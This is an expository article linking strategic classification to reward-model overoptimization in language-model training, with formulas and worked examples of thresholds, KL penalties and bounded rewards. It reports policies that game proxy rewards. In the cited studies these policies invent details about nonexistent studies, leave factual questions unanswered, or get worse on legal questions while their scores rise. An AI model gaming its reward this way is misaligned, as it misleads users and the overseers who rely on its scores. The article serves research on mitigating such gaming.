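# Strategy-robust classification and conservative reward models: what carries over and how well it works

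## Gaming a classifier and overoptimizing a reward model

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that designs decision rules for people who can see the rule and change their behaviour to pass it. For instance, a bank that publishes its credit-scoring formula should expect applicants to arrange their accounts to suit it. Language models present a similar problem. Developers commonly train them to earn high scores from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and they often learn to give answers that score well without being good. Can methods for designing rules that people will try to game help developers build rewards that a trained model will not exploit?

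Researchers in both fields often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether a remedy from one field works in the other depends on the details of the two games, which are less alike than the shared adage suggests.

### The classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses school admission as an example. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with how well its children do at school, so an admissions office might reasonably use it as a criterion. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

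The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each possible set of features. Contestant starts with features x, sees f, and may move to other features y at a cost c(x, y). His best response is the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so he moves only when he can reach some accepted y at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that her decision on the altered features matches the true label of the original ones. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and a follower responds to it.

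Suppose the school admits families with 100 books, and a book costs 0.05 on this scale. A family with 70 books spends 1.5 and gets in. A family with 50 would have to spend 2.5, so it doesn't buy any. Every family with more than 60 books now gets in, including many the school meant to turn away. The natural remedy is to raise the threshold to account for these purchases.

In a more realistic version of the game, Jury does not know everyone's true label and has to learn from a sample of labelled cases. The sample shows people before they had a rule to respond to. The training data for reward models has the same problem.

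### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The reward pipeline starts with a language model that already writes passable answers. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, this model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and released 64,832 comparisons.

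They then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A gap of 1 between the scores means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the comparisons, which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down until the gaps fit the choices. Only the gaps matter, so the score has no natural zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the penalized objective below.

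The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that scores highest. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution. Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) at n = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same response, picking the best of 256 copies doesn't change the distribution, so the true divergence is zero.

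Reinforcement learning changes the parameters themselves. Left to maximize r alone, the policy can drift to responses unlike anything the reward model has seen, so developers subtract a KL penalty. For each response the policy receives

r(y) − β log[policy(y) / reference(y)],

where the reference is usually the policy as it stood before this stage and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned.

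This objective has an exact solution. For any given prompt the best policy is

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this solution back into the objective. The expected penalized reward of any policy then equals β log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the solution. The first term is fixed and the divergence cannot be negative, so the best one can do is make it zero.

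The exponential can turn a small error in the reward into a large change in the policy. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5, the error multiplies that response's odds by about 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 0.1. However, a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score.

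Actual training only approximates the formula. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) compared the formula with a policy they trained with direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for fitting a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy achieved about half the gain the ideal solution would have given at the same KL divergence.

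### Overoptimization and the gold reward

Optimizing a policy against a reward model almost always raises the score the model assigns, but people may not prefer the results. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers judge summaries from policies optimized to different degrees, and found that human preference first rose with optimization and then fell. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. The proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, keeps rising while the gold reward, the score treated as the truth, stalls or falls.

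Tracing the whole curve with human judgments is expensive because each point requires many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold score during optimization. Most later experiments on the subject use this method.

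As KL divergence increases, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is back to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later. Proxies that were trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

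Noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky errors, but the gold reward would still rise slowly. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses that lie outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Like the books in the attic, length went along with quality until somebody had a reason to produce it for its own sake.

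They also found that a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward attainable at a given divergence. It acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

With a penalty in place, the downturn can be so shallow that it looks like a plateau. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies under a KL penalty and treated the average of two gold models as the true reward. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Across four pairings of policy and proxy, 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain came with no matching gain in gold reward. Neither proxy checked facts, and what the policies learned depended on what the proxy scored highly. One proxy favored confident specifics, and policies trained against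 it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other favored shows of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

More preference data delays overoptimization, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm itself, so ten times the data raises it by only about 2.3 nats.

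When questions have an answer key, overoptimization can be measured without a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training and corrected 4 that it had missed. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

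Most tasks have no answer key, so someone has to choose a judge, and the possible judges disagree. A gold model can only reveal where the proxy differs from it. Gao and colleagues note that their method misses the gap between the labels and what people intend, as when a labeller picks a response that only looks right. Human raters also disagree. Stiennon and colleagues' own researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 60% to 75%. Language models prompted to act as judges have their own blind spots and stylistic preferences, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

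In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment, the two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs, while judges from other model families agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87%. Both gold models belong to the same series, which may account for some of the difference. Even high agreement on ordinary pairs is only modestly reassuring. Choi and colleagues show that two proxies with the same average correlation with human ratings can produce different curves of human-rated quality, because optimization shifts weight to the top-scoring responses and the result then depends on how good those responses are. A claim that a method eliminates overoptimization is therefore relative to the judge used to measure it.

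### The two games side by side

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explicitly treats training from human feedback as a Stackelberg game, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) designs rewards on the same basis. The developer is the leader and fixes the reward model and β, the weight on the KL penalty. The policy optimizer is the follower, and its best response is the policy that maximizes reward minus that penalty. On this view, reward hacking is expected, and Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor exploiting a badly written contract.

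| | Strategic classification | Reward optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Jury, who publishes a classifier | The developer, who fixes a reward model and β |
| Agent | A person with features x | The policy, under training or best-of-n sampling |
| Cost of moving | Money or effort, c(x, y) | β times the KL divergence from the reference; for best-of-n, the number of samples |
| What the designer wants | The right decision about the original features | A high gold reward for the response produced |
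| What counts as gaming | Changing the features to win a decision that the original ones do not merit | Raising the proxy reward without raising the gold reward |

The correspondence is close enough to be useful, but it breaks down in two places. First, training on the rule creates the policy, whereas a family has its books and its children before the school announces anything. Jury must find out what a book costs. The developer sets β, can stop training early and, unlike Jury, can run the optimizer, inspect the result and change the reward before anyone uses the model. Second, the developer's follower is an optimizer that has only the scores of the responses it samples, not the rule itself, and it may stop well short of a best response. A defence built for perfect best responders could then be stricter than it needs to be.

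The other difference is that the policy seldom has an original true type to recover. Jury is right when her decision fits the family as it was before it bought the books. A developer wants the new response to be good and does not much care what the reference policy would have written, since the point of training is to move away from it. Remedies that work by inferring what an agent was like before it changed therefore have little to recover here. The legal model is a partial exception, because on 141 questions it had the right answer before training replaced it with a wrong one. A closer parallel is later work on agents that can improve as well as game. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) traces this work to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), who showed that a linear scoring rule can lead rational agents to put their effort into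 changes that make them better.

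## Raised thresholds in strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues leave this kind of improvement out of their game. For one family of cost functions, Jury, the player who sets the classifier, can come close to the best possible result by raising her threshold by as much as people are willing to fake their scores.

### Why the best rule is a threshold

A cost is separable, in the terms of Hardt and colleagues, if it has the form

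c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where c₁ scores the features a person starts with and c₂ scores the features he ends up with. In the simplest case the two scores are the same. A household's books have a total price, and the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the difference between two totals. Getting rid of books is free. The definition also guarantees everyone at least one free option, so nobody has to pay merely to apply.

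Suppose Jury publishes a rule that accepts many different combinations of features. Contestant only wants to get in, so he looks for the accepted combination with the lowest c₂, which we can call s. He moves if s − c₁(x) is below 2, the value of acceptance. The rule therefore admits only people whose starting score is above s − 2. A threshold that accepts anyone whose final score is at least s would admit the same people, so Jury can use that instead. If she wants to admit the people who start above 5, she sets the threshold at 7.

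This makes Jury's problem much easier, because she has to find only one number. She can do that quickly even when no efficient algorithm could learn the true classifier. But it also limits her accuracy, because once people have responded, a fixed rule can sort them only by c₁. If two people have the same c₁ and only one is qualified, Jury must admit both or neither. The best accuracy she can reach, which Hardt and colleagues call the strategic maximum, may therefore be well below 100%.

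Their Algorithm 1 finds the threshold from m labelled examples:

1. It computes each example's starting score, c₁(x).
2. For each example, it takes the highest value of c₂ that lies between the starting score and that score plus 2. This is a candidate threshold, roughly the highest one the person would pay to meet. One further candidate, infinity, rejects everybody.
3. For each candidate s, it works out which examples would get in after gaming, namely those with a starting score of at least s − 2, and counts how often this disagrees with their true labels.
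4. It publishes the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

The count in step 3 changes only when s − 2 passes one of the examples, so these m + 1 candidates cover every case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the published threshold comes within ε of the strategic maximum, provided that

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes about 395,000 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a search for a single number will usually need far fewer.

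### A worked example

Suppose 100 agents have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the 50 who score above 5 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs 1 and being accepted is worth 2, so each agent will raise its score by up to 2 points to be accepted.

If Jury ignores gaming and sets the threshold at 5, everyone who starts above 3 gets in, including 20 unqualified agents. If she sets it at 7, she admits everyone who starts above 5, which is all 50 qualified agents and no others. However, the 20 qualified agents who start between 5 and 7 now have to raise their scores to get in.

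Now suppose a fifth of the agents, also spread evenly, can gain up to 4 points, either because points cost them half as much or because they value acceptance twice as highly. At a threshold of 7, these agents are accepted if they start above 3, including 4 who are unqualified. A threshold of 9 would reject those 4, but it would also reject the 16 qualified ordinary agents who start between 5 and 7. Any threshold between 7 and 9 also makes more than 4 mistakes, so Jury should stay at 7. Knowing that some agents can gain 4 points doesn't help her unless she can tell which ones.

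*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti et al., 2021) proves that with separable costs, the number of examples Jury needs to learn a rule stays small however much agents differ in how they value acceptance. But learning only gets her close to the best available rule, which makes four mistakes here.

### Several routes to acceptance

People often have more than one way to fake, and they will take whichever has the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues therefore model the cost of faking as the minimum of k separable costs, one for each way.

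Algorithm 2 gives each route its own score and threshold, and accepts only people who pass all k thresholds. Jury needs all of them because some changes have a cost on one route but are free on another. If she sets a threshold on only one route's score, people will use another route to raise that score at little cost. When she tests a set of thresholds on her examples, she has to count a person as accepted if any one route would let him pass them all at a cost below 2.

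Requiring an input to pass all k thresholds means taking the lowest of k verdicts, just as worst-case optimization takes the lowest score from several reward models. This protects only against routes that Jury has listed. It also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm tries every combination of candidate thresholds, or about a billion for 1,000 examples and three routes.

With enough routes, this form can represent any cost function on a finite set of possible features, but the number of routes may grow with the square of the size of that set. For general costs the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute the strategic maximum to within 1/N^η, where N is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. This holds even if Jury knows everybody's true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. The proof uses only two costs,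 1.5, which makes a move worthwhile, and 2.5, which doesn't. It arranges them so that Jury can beat a baseline only by solving a logic problem known to be hard. The margin in the theorem shrinks as the population grows, so the result does not rule out an efficient method that stays within one percentage point of the maximum.

Linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, have a similar problem outside the separable case. Sundaram and colleagues show that finding the best linear rule for a sample is NP-hard when agents' preferences can take any form, even if a given change is equally difficult for everyone. If the difficulty varies from person to person, the paper's measure of how hard linear rules are to learn becomes infinite with as few as two features.

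### The review-spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on 7,076 "tips" (short user comments about places) from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They used the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

The cost they meant was mostly lost revenue. A spammer can easily delete a link to malware, but then the message no longer serves its purpose. They therefore assigned a cost of 1 to reducing features such as the number of links, phone numbers and email addresses, and to gaining followers. Adding words or capital letters had a cost of only 0.1. They described these values as rather arbitrary. The features that are most costly for a spammer to give up are also typical marks of spam, so a threshold on the cost score makes a plausible filter.

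They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that ignores gaming. The SVM would have done very badly if the cost function had been known perfectly, so they deliberately gave their own algorithm a wrong one. The true cost included a squared-distance term that no separable cost can express, and they added random noise to the prices. In one set of tests, the assumed prices pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones. They also varied how much gaming spammers were willing to do to get through. The algorithm was more accurate than the SVM even with substantial errors in the cost and only a small amount of gaming.

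They then built hybrids by mixing the SVM's weights into the assumed prices in steps of 25%. The hybrids can use what the SVM has learned about which messages are spam, whereas the original algorithm ranks messages by those prices alone. At 100%, the hybrid is the SVM with its threshold moved to allow for gaming. The hybrids were more accurate over a wide range of settings, which suggests that a designer can often keep an existing classifier and make it more conservative.

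However, the experiment involved no actual spammers. The researchers calculated each response from the true cost, so the results show that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs, but not that spammers best-respond.

In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) criticized work in the field for relying on fixed, known costs and said its algorithms were not widely used. Their method predicts how users would change their data in response to the current classifier, trains the classifier on the changed data, and repeats. A yes-or-no decision provides no gradient for training, so they replace it with a smooth curve. The method can handle neural networks and costs that are not separable. A designer who is unsure of the cost can list a range of plausible costs and train the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

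### Giving manipulable data less weight

A reward model gives a graded score, so a closer comparison may be a designer who makes graded decisions. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study such a designer, for example a search engine that wants each website's ranking to match its quality. The engine observes

x = quality + m × w × gaming ability,

where w is the weight that the ranking puts on x and m is how easy x is to manipulate. The more the ranking depends on the data, the more websites distort the data, and some are better at this than others.

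In the numerical example, m is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the designer also chooses the best constant to add to the ranking, the average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term is the error from making too little use of real differences in quality, and the second is the error from the noise that gaming introduces.

| Designer's approach | Weight w | Average squared error |
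|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Estimate the weight before anyone games | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who fails to anticipate gaming does no better than one who ignores the data. Repeated re-estimation removes most of the error, and setting the weight below the re-estimated value removes a little more. At the re-estimated weight of 0.68, the ranking already fits the data as well as it can, so a small cut barely worsens the fit. But it still discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative.

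Sticking to the lower weight takes some discipline. Once websites have responded to a weight of 0.59, a new analysis of the data would give 0.74 as the best weight, but a designer who switched to it would bring the gaming back.

In this model the error comes from unequal gaming ability. If every website inflated its data equally, the designer could subtract the inflation. Similarly, Jury in the worked example could fully correct for a gain of 2 points until some agents could gain 4. The advice can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability. A college, for example, may care about a student's skill at preparing for tests because it helps in later courses. In the numerical example, the designer should put more weight on the data than re-estimation recommends once gaming ability makes up over 38% of what she wants to measure. The same may be true if she wants to encourage the gaming behaviour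 itself.

When there are several features, Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on the ones that are easiest to manipulate. In a reward model, length would be an obvious candidate.

### Randomizing the rule

Sometimes Jury has no room to raise the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two types of people in equal numbers. Type 2 is qualified and type 1 is not, but type 1 can pass for type 2 at a cost of 0.5. Being accepted is worth 1. Any fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because if it accepts type 2, everyone in type 1 will pass for type 2. Jury can do better by always accepting type 2 and accepting type 1 half the time. Faking then raises a type 1 person's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so type 1 people don't fake. Jury is right about all of type 2 and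 half of type 1, for an accuracy of 75%.

Randomness can even separate qualified people from unqualified people who can imitate them at no cost. Suppose there are three equal groups, and only the second and third are qualified. People in the first can pass for the second at no cost, and moving from either of these to the third costs 0.9. Jury always accepts the third group, never accepts the second, and accepts the first a tenth of the time. People in the second group gain 1 by moving to the third, so they move. People in the first would gain only 0.9, which doesn't exceed the cost, so they stay. Accuracy is about 97%, against at most two thirds for any fixed rule, but everyone in the second group has to bear a cost of 0.9 to be accepted, even though they were already qualified.

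Like underweighting, randomizing requires commitment. In the first example, after everyone has chosen not to fake, Jury can see exactly who is qualified and would do better to drop the lottery. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, she has this incentive whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They suggest that an institution may find it easier to commit to collecting noisier information than to commit to a lottery.

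In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) tested randomization on data about house prices, consumer credit and card fraud. They published two decision trees and tossed a coin to choose which one made each decision. People who could game either tree alone often could not game both. The largest gains in accuracy over the best single tree were 0.15 on the housing data, 0.08 on credit and 0.13 on fraud. Randomization helped only when the cost of gaming was intermediate, because nobody games at high costs and everybody games both trees at low costs. Using more than two trees helped little. As in the spam experiment, the researchers calculated the agents' responses and assumed a known cost shared by all agents.

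They also tried keeping a single tree secret. At first this worked as well as the lottery or better, but the advantage disappeared as agents pooled their results, after about 100 observations on the fraud data. A policy in training can collect far more observations than that, so secrecy alone is unlikely to protect a fixed reward model. A lottery between reward models might not help much either, because over many samples the policy would learn to maximize their average.

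### The burden on the qualified

A stricter rule makes qualified people work harder to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a rule's social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to pass it. They assume that changing one's features to look more likely to be qualified costs more the larger the change, and that changing them to look less likely is free. Under these conditions, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming also imposes a higher burden.

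The 100 agents show the trade-off. When all of them can gain up to 2 points, the three thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Unqualified agents admitted | Accuracy | Average burden per qualified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

Raising the threshold by one point improves accuracy as much as raising it by a second point, but adds only a third as much burden. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold in the middle. An aid agency, for example, needs to avoid wasting supplies on false claims, but it also shouldn't make disaster victims prove their need at great expense.

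Raising the threshold can also burden some groups more than others. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each extra point costs everyone the same, raising the threshold widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. If points cost Black borrowers more, as Milli and colleagues think plausible, the gap grows faster. These results are calculated from assumed costs, because the data do not show what anyone spent to improve a score.

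They also doubt that people play best responses, at least at first. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations, and such knowledge takes time to spread. Until people have learned to game well, a fully raised threshold turns away qualified people who don't know how to raise their scores to meet it. An institution could instead start with the ordinary threshold and raise it gradually. A conservative reward model could similarly give low scores to good responses.

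### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee for Algorithm 1 requires Jury to know the cost function. The spam experiment suggests that a rough estimate may be enough, and Levanon and Rosenfeld's method can use a range of costs instead of a single one, but someone still has to specify which changes are easy to make. A developer sets the penalty for changing the policy, but doesn't know which responses the reward model overrates, and so doesn't know what the policy can gain under that penalty.

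The guarantee also assumes that the people who face the rule resemble those in the sample, apart from the changes they make in response to it. A strict rule can itself break this assumption because, as Milli and colleagues note, some qualified people may not apply if passing is too burdensome.

Finally, manipulation must leave each person's true label unchanged, a condition that Sundaram and colleagues state explicitly. Lv, Zheng and colleagues object in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that the standard model often overlooks real improvement. A job applicant who completes a relevant training course may be better qualified, but a rule that treats the change as gaming could still reject her. A reward that marked down every departure from the reference policy would likewise penalize real improvements.

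## Threshold rewards under a KL penalty

Jury can raise her threshold, put less weight on data that people can manipulate, or choose between rules at random. The corresponding changes to a reward model are lowering every score, shrinking all the scores, and drawing the reward model at random. But if the policy reaches its best response, these changes do nothing that the developer couldn't do by adjusting β, the weight on the KL penalty, or by averaging the reward models.

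### Shifting, scaling and randomizing

Take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and divide its value for one response by its value for another. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

policy(y₁) / policy(y₂) = [reference(y₁) / reference(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β].

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, derives the same formula. The policy depends on the scores only through the gaps between them.

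Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the policy stays the same, as Rafailov and colleagues showed. A higher threshold works for Jury because people can stay as they are when reaching it isn't worth the effort. The policy, however, has to produce some response, and lowering every score equally doesn't make any response more attractive relative to the others.

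Halving every score halves the gaps between scores, which has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β. Frankel and Kartik advise underweighting manipulable data, and applying that advice to the whole score amounts to raising β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty mostly acted like early stopping.

Suppose a developer has two reward models, A and B, and tosses a coin to decide which one scores each response. The expected reward for a response y is then ½r_A(y) + ½r_B(y), so a policy that maximizes expected reward behaves as it would if the developer had used the mean of the two models. A lottery helped Jury because her fixed rules could only accept or reject, whereas a fixed reward model can already give scores in between.

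The mean may still be a better reward than either model alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs. As the number of models n grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches what the distribution's mean reward would give, with a gap of order 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore removes reward hacking if that mean equals the gold reward, but if the models share a bias, the policy ends up optimizing the biased mean.

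These results depend on how the developer optimizes. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the responses, so halving the scores doesn't change which one it selects. A lottery over the models still differs from their mean under best-of-n, however. Suppose model A scores an exploit 10 and model B scores it 0, while both score a good answer 2. When the sample contains both responses, the mean always ranks the exploit higher, but a coin toss between the models does so only half the time.

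Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, is another exception. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this removes both the shift and the scale of the rewards. Halving the rewards therefore changes nothing, although doubling β still has an effect. In groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so even a nonlinear transformation that never reverses that order has no effect unless it creates ties.

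The formula also describes only the optimal policy, which training seldom reaches, so two methods with the same optimum can produce different policies in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically makes the current policy the new reference. The exponents add up across rounds, so k rounds should give the same final policy as one round with a penalty of β/k. In the experiments, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

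A change to the reward must shrink some score gaps more than others to have an effect at the optimum that adjusting β can't reproduce. It can transform the scores nonlinearly, as a ceiling does, or lower the scores of particular responses, as pessimistic fine-tuning does. A threshold is the most extreme nonlinear transformation.

### The best reward between 0 and B

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* studies which reward a developer should give the policy. The developer has a score u(y) for each response y, learned from preference data, and the paper treats this score as the user's utility. She can choose any reward between 0 and some bound B, not necessarily u, and she aims to maximize the average of u under the policy's best response to that reward.

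A user may do better by exaggerating her preferences than by reporting u truthfully, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, including its faults. If the reference policy seldom gives the answers she prefers, exaggerating can make the trained policy give them more often.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that, for each prompt, the best reward has a threshold m:

- a response with u(y) below m gets a reward of 0;
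- a response with u(y) above m gets the full reward B;
- a response with u(y) exactly equal to m can get anything in between.

The threshold also has to equal the average utility of the policy that results from it. The proof turns on what happens when the developer raises the reward of a single response slightly. Average utility then changes at the rate

(1/β) × policy(y) × [u(y) − average utility].

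Raising the reward for one response takes probability away from all the others. This helps whenever the response is better than the current average, however slightly, so the developer should raise its reward all the way to B. By the same reasoning, she should lower the reward to 0 for every response worse than the average.

This condition looks circular, because the threshold depends on the policy and the policy on the threshold. But the developer can find the threshold without training anything. She defines

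F(m) = average over reference responses of w(y) × [u(y) − m],

where w(y) is exp(B/β) if u(y) is at least m, and 1 otherwise. F falls steadily as m rises, and it crosses zero at the correct threshold. In practice, she samples some responses from the reference policy, scores them and searches by bisection. If F is positive at the midpoint of the current range, the threshold lies in the upper half, and if it is negative, in the lower half. She then repeats the search on that half.

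Unlike Jury's raised threshold, this one makes no allowance for faking. It only marks the point above which a response improves on the average.

### A worked example

The paper illustrates the idea with a political question. The reference policy gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

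With these utilities as the reward, the neutral answer's odds rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Its probability goes from 10% to 23%, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The probability then goes from 10% to 69%, and the expected utility is 1.69.

Bisection finds the matching threshold quickly. F is 0.55 at m = 1.5 and −0.17 at m = 1.75, so the threshold lies between these values. Further steps converge to 1.69, which is also the expected utility.

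With only two responses, however, a threshold is just another way of choosing β. Using the true utilities as rewards with β = 1/3 would produce the same policy. The two approaches differ only when there are three or more responses.

The paper's example has no exploit. To add one, suppose the reference policy has a 0.001 probability of producing a response that the reward model scores at 10 but that is worth 0 to the user. This probability comes out of the neutral answer's share, which falls to 0.099. The developer sees only the proxy scores of 1, 2 and 10 and computes the threshold from them.

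| Reward given to the policy | Left-leaning | Neutral | Exploit | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| Raw proxy, β = 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 0.16 |
| Raw proxy, best possible β (about 3.7) | 86.4% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 1.11 |
| Proxy capped at 3, β = 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 1.22 |
| Threshold with B = 3, β = 1 | 30.9% | 68.4% | 0.7% | 1.68 |

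The exploit gets 87% of the probability under the raw proxy and 0.7% under the threshold reward. A reward between 0 and B can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most exp(B/β), which is about 20 here. An exploit that starts with odds of one in a thousand can't become common under this limit, however highly the reward model scores it.

Adjusting the KL penalty's weight, β, doesn't solve the problem on its own. A β large enough to limit the probability of the exploit also limits that of the neutral answer, and even the best choice of β barely improves on the reference policy. A threshold reward lets the developer favour the neutral answer strongly without favouring the exploit even more.

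Most of this protection comes from bounding the reward. A plain cap at 3 restrains the exploit just as well, and a cap at 2 with β = 1/3 would give exactly the same policy as the threshold reward. But to choose that cap, the developer would have to know that scores above 2 add nothing.

The protection also depends on the exploit being rare. If its reference probability is 0.01 instead of 0.001, its high score raises the average enough to move the threshold to about 2.6. The neutral answer then falls below the threshold and gets a reward of 0. The exploit ends up with 17% of the probability, and expected true utility drops to 0.91, below the reference policy's 1.08. In this example, the neutral answer loses its reward once the exploit's reference probability exceeds about 0.006.

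The theorem does not cover this kind of failure because it assumes the learned reward is the user's utility. If the two differ, the policy that is best under the learned reward may be bad for the user. The threshold counteracts bias in the reference policy by making the reward stronger, not more conservative.

The theorem also doesn't explain why rewards should be bounded. Under its assumptions, a higher B can only help, because it gives the developer more rewards to choose from. The case for a bound comes from experiments on reward hacking, and the developer has to choose B by trial and error.

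### Tests of the threshold reward

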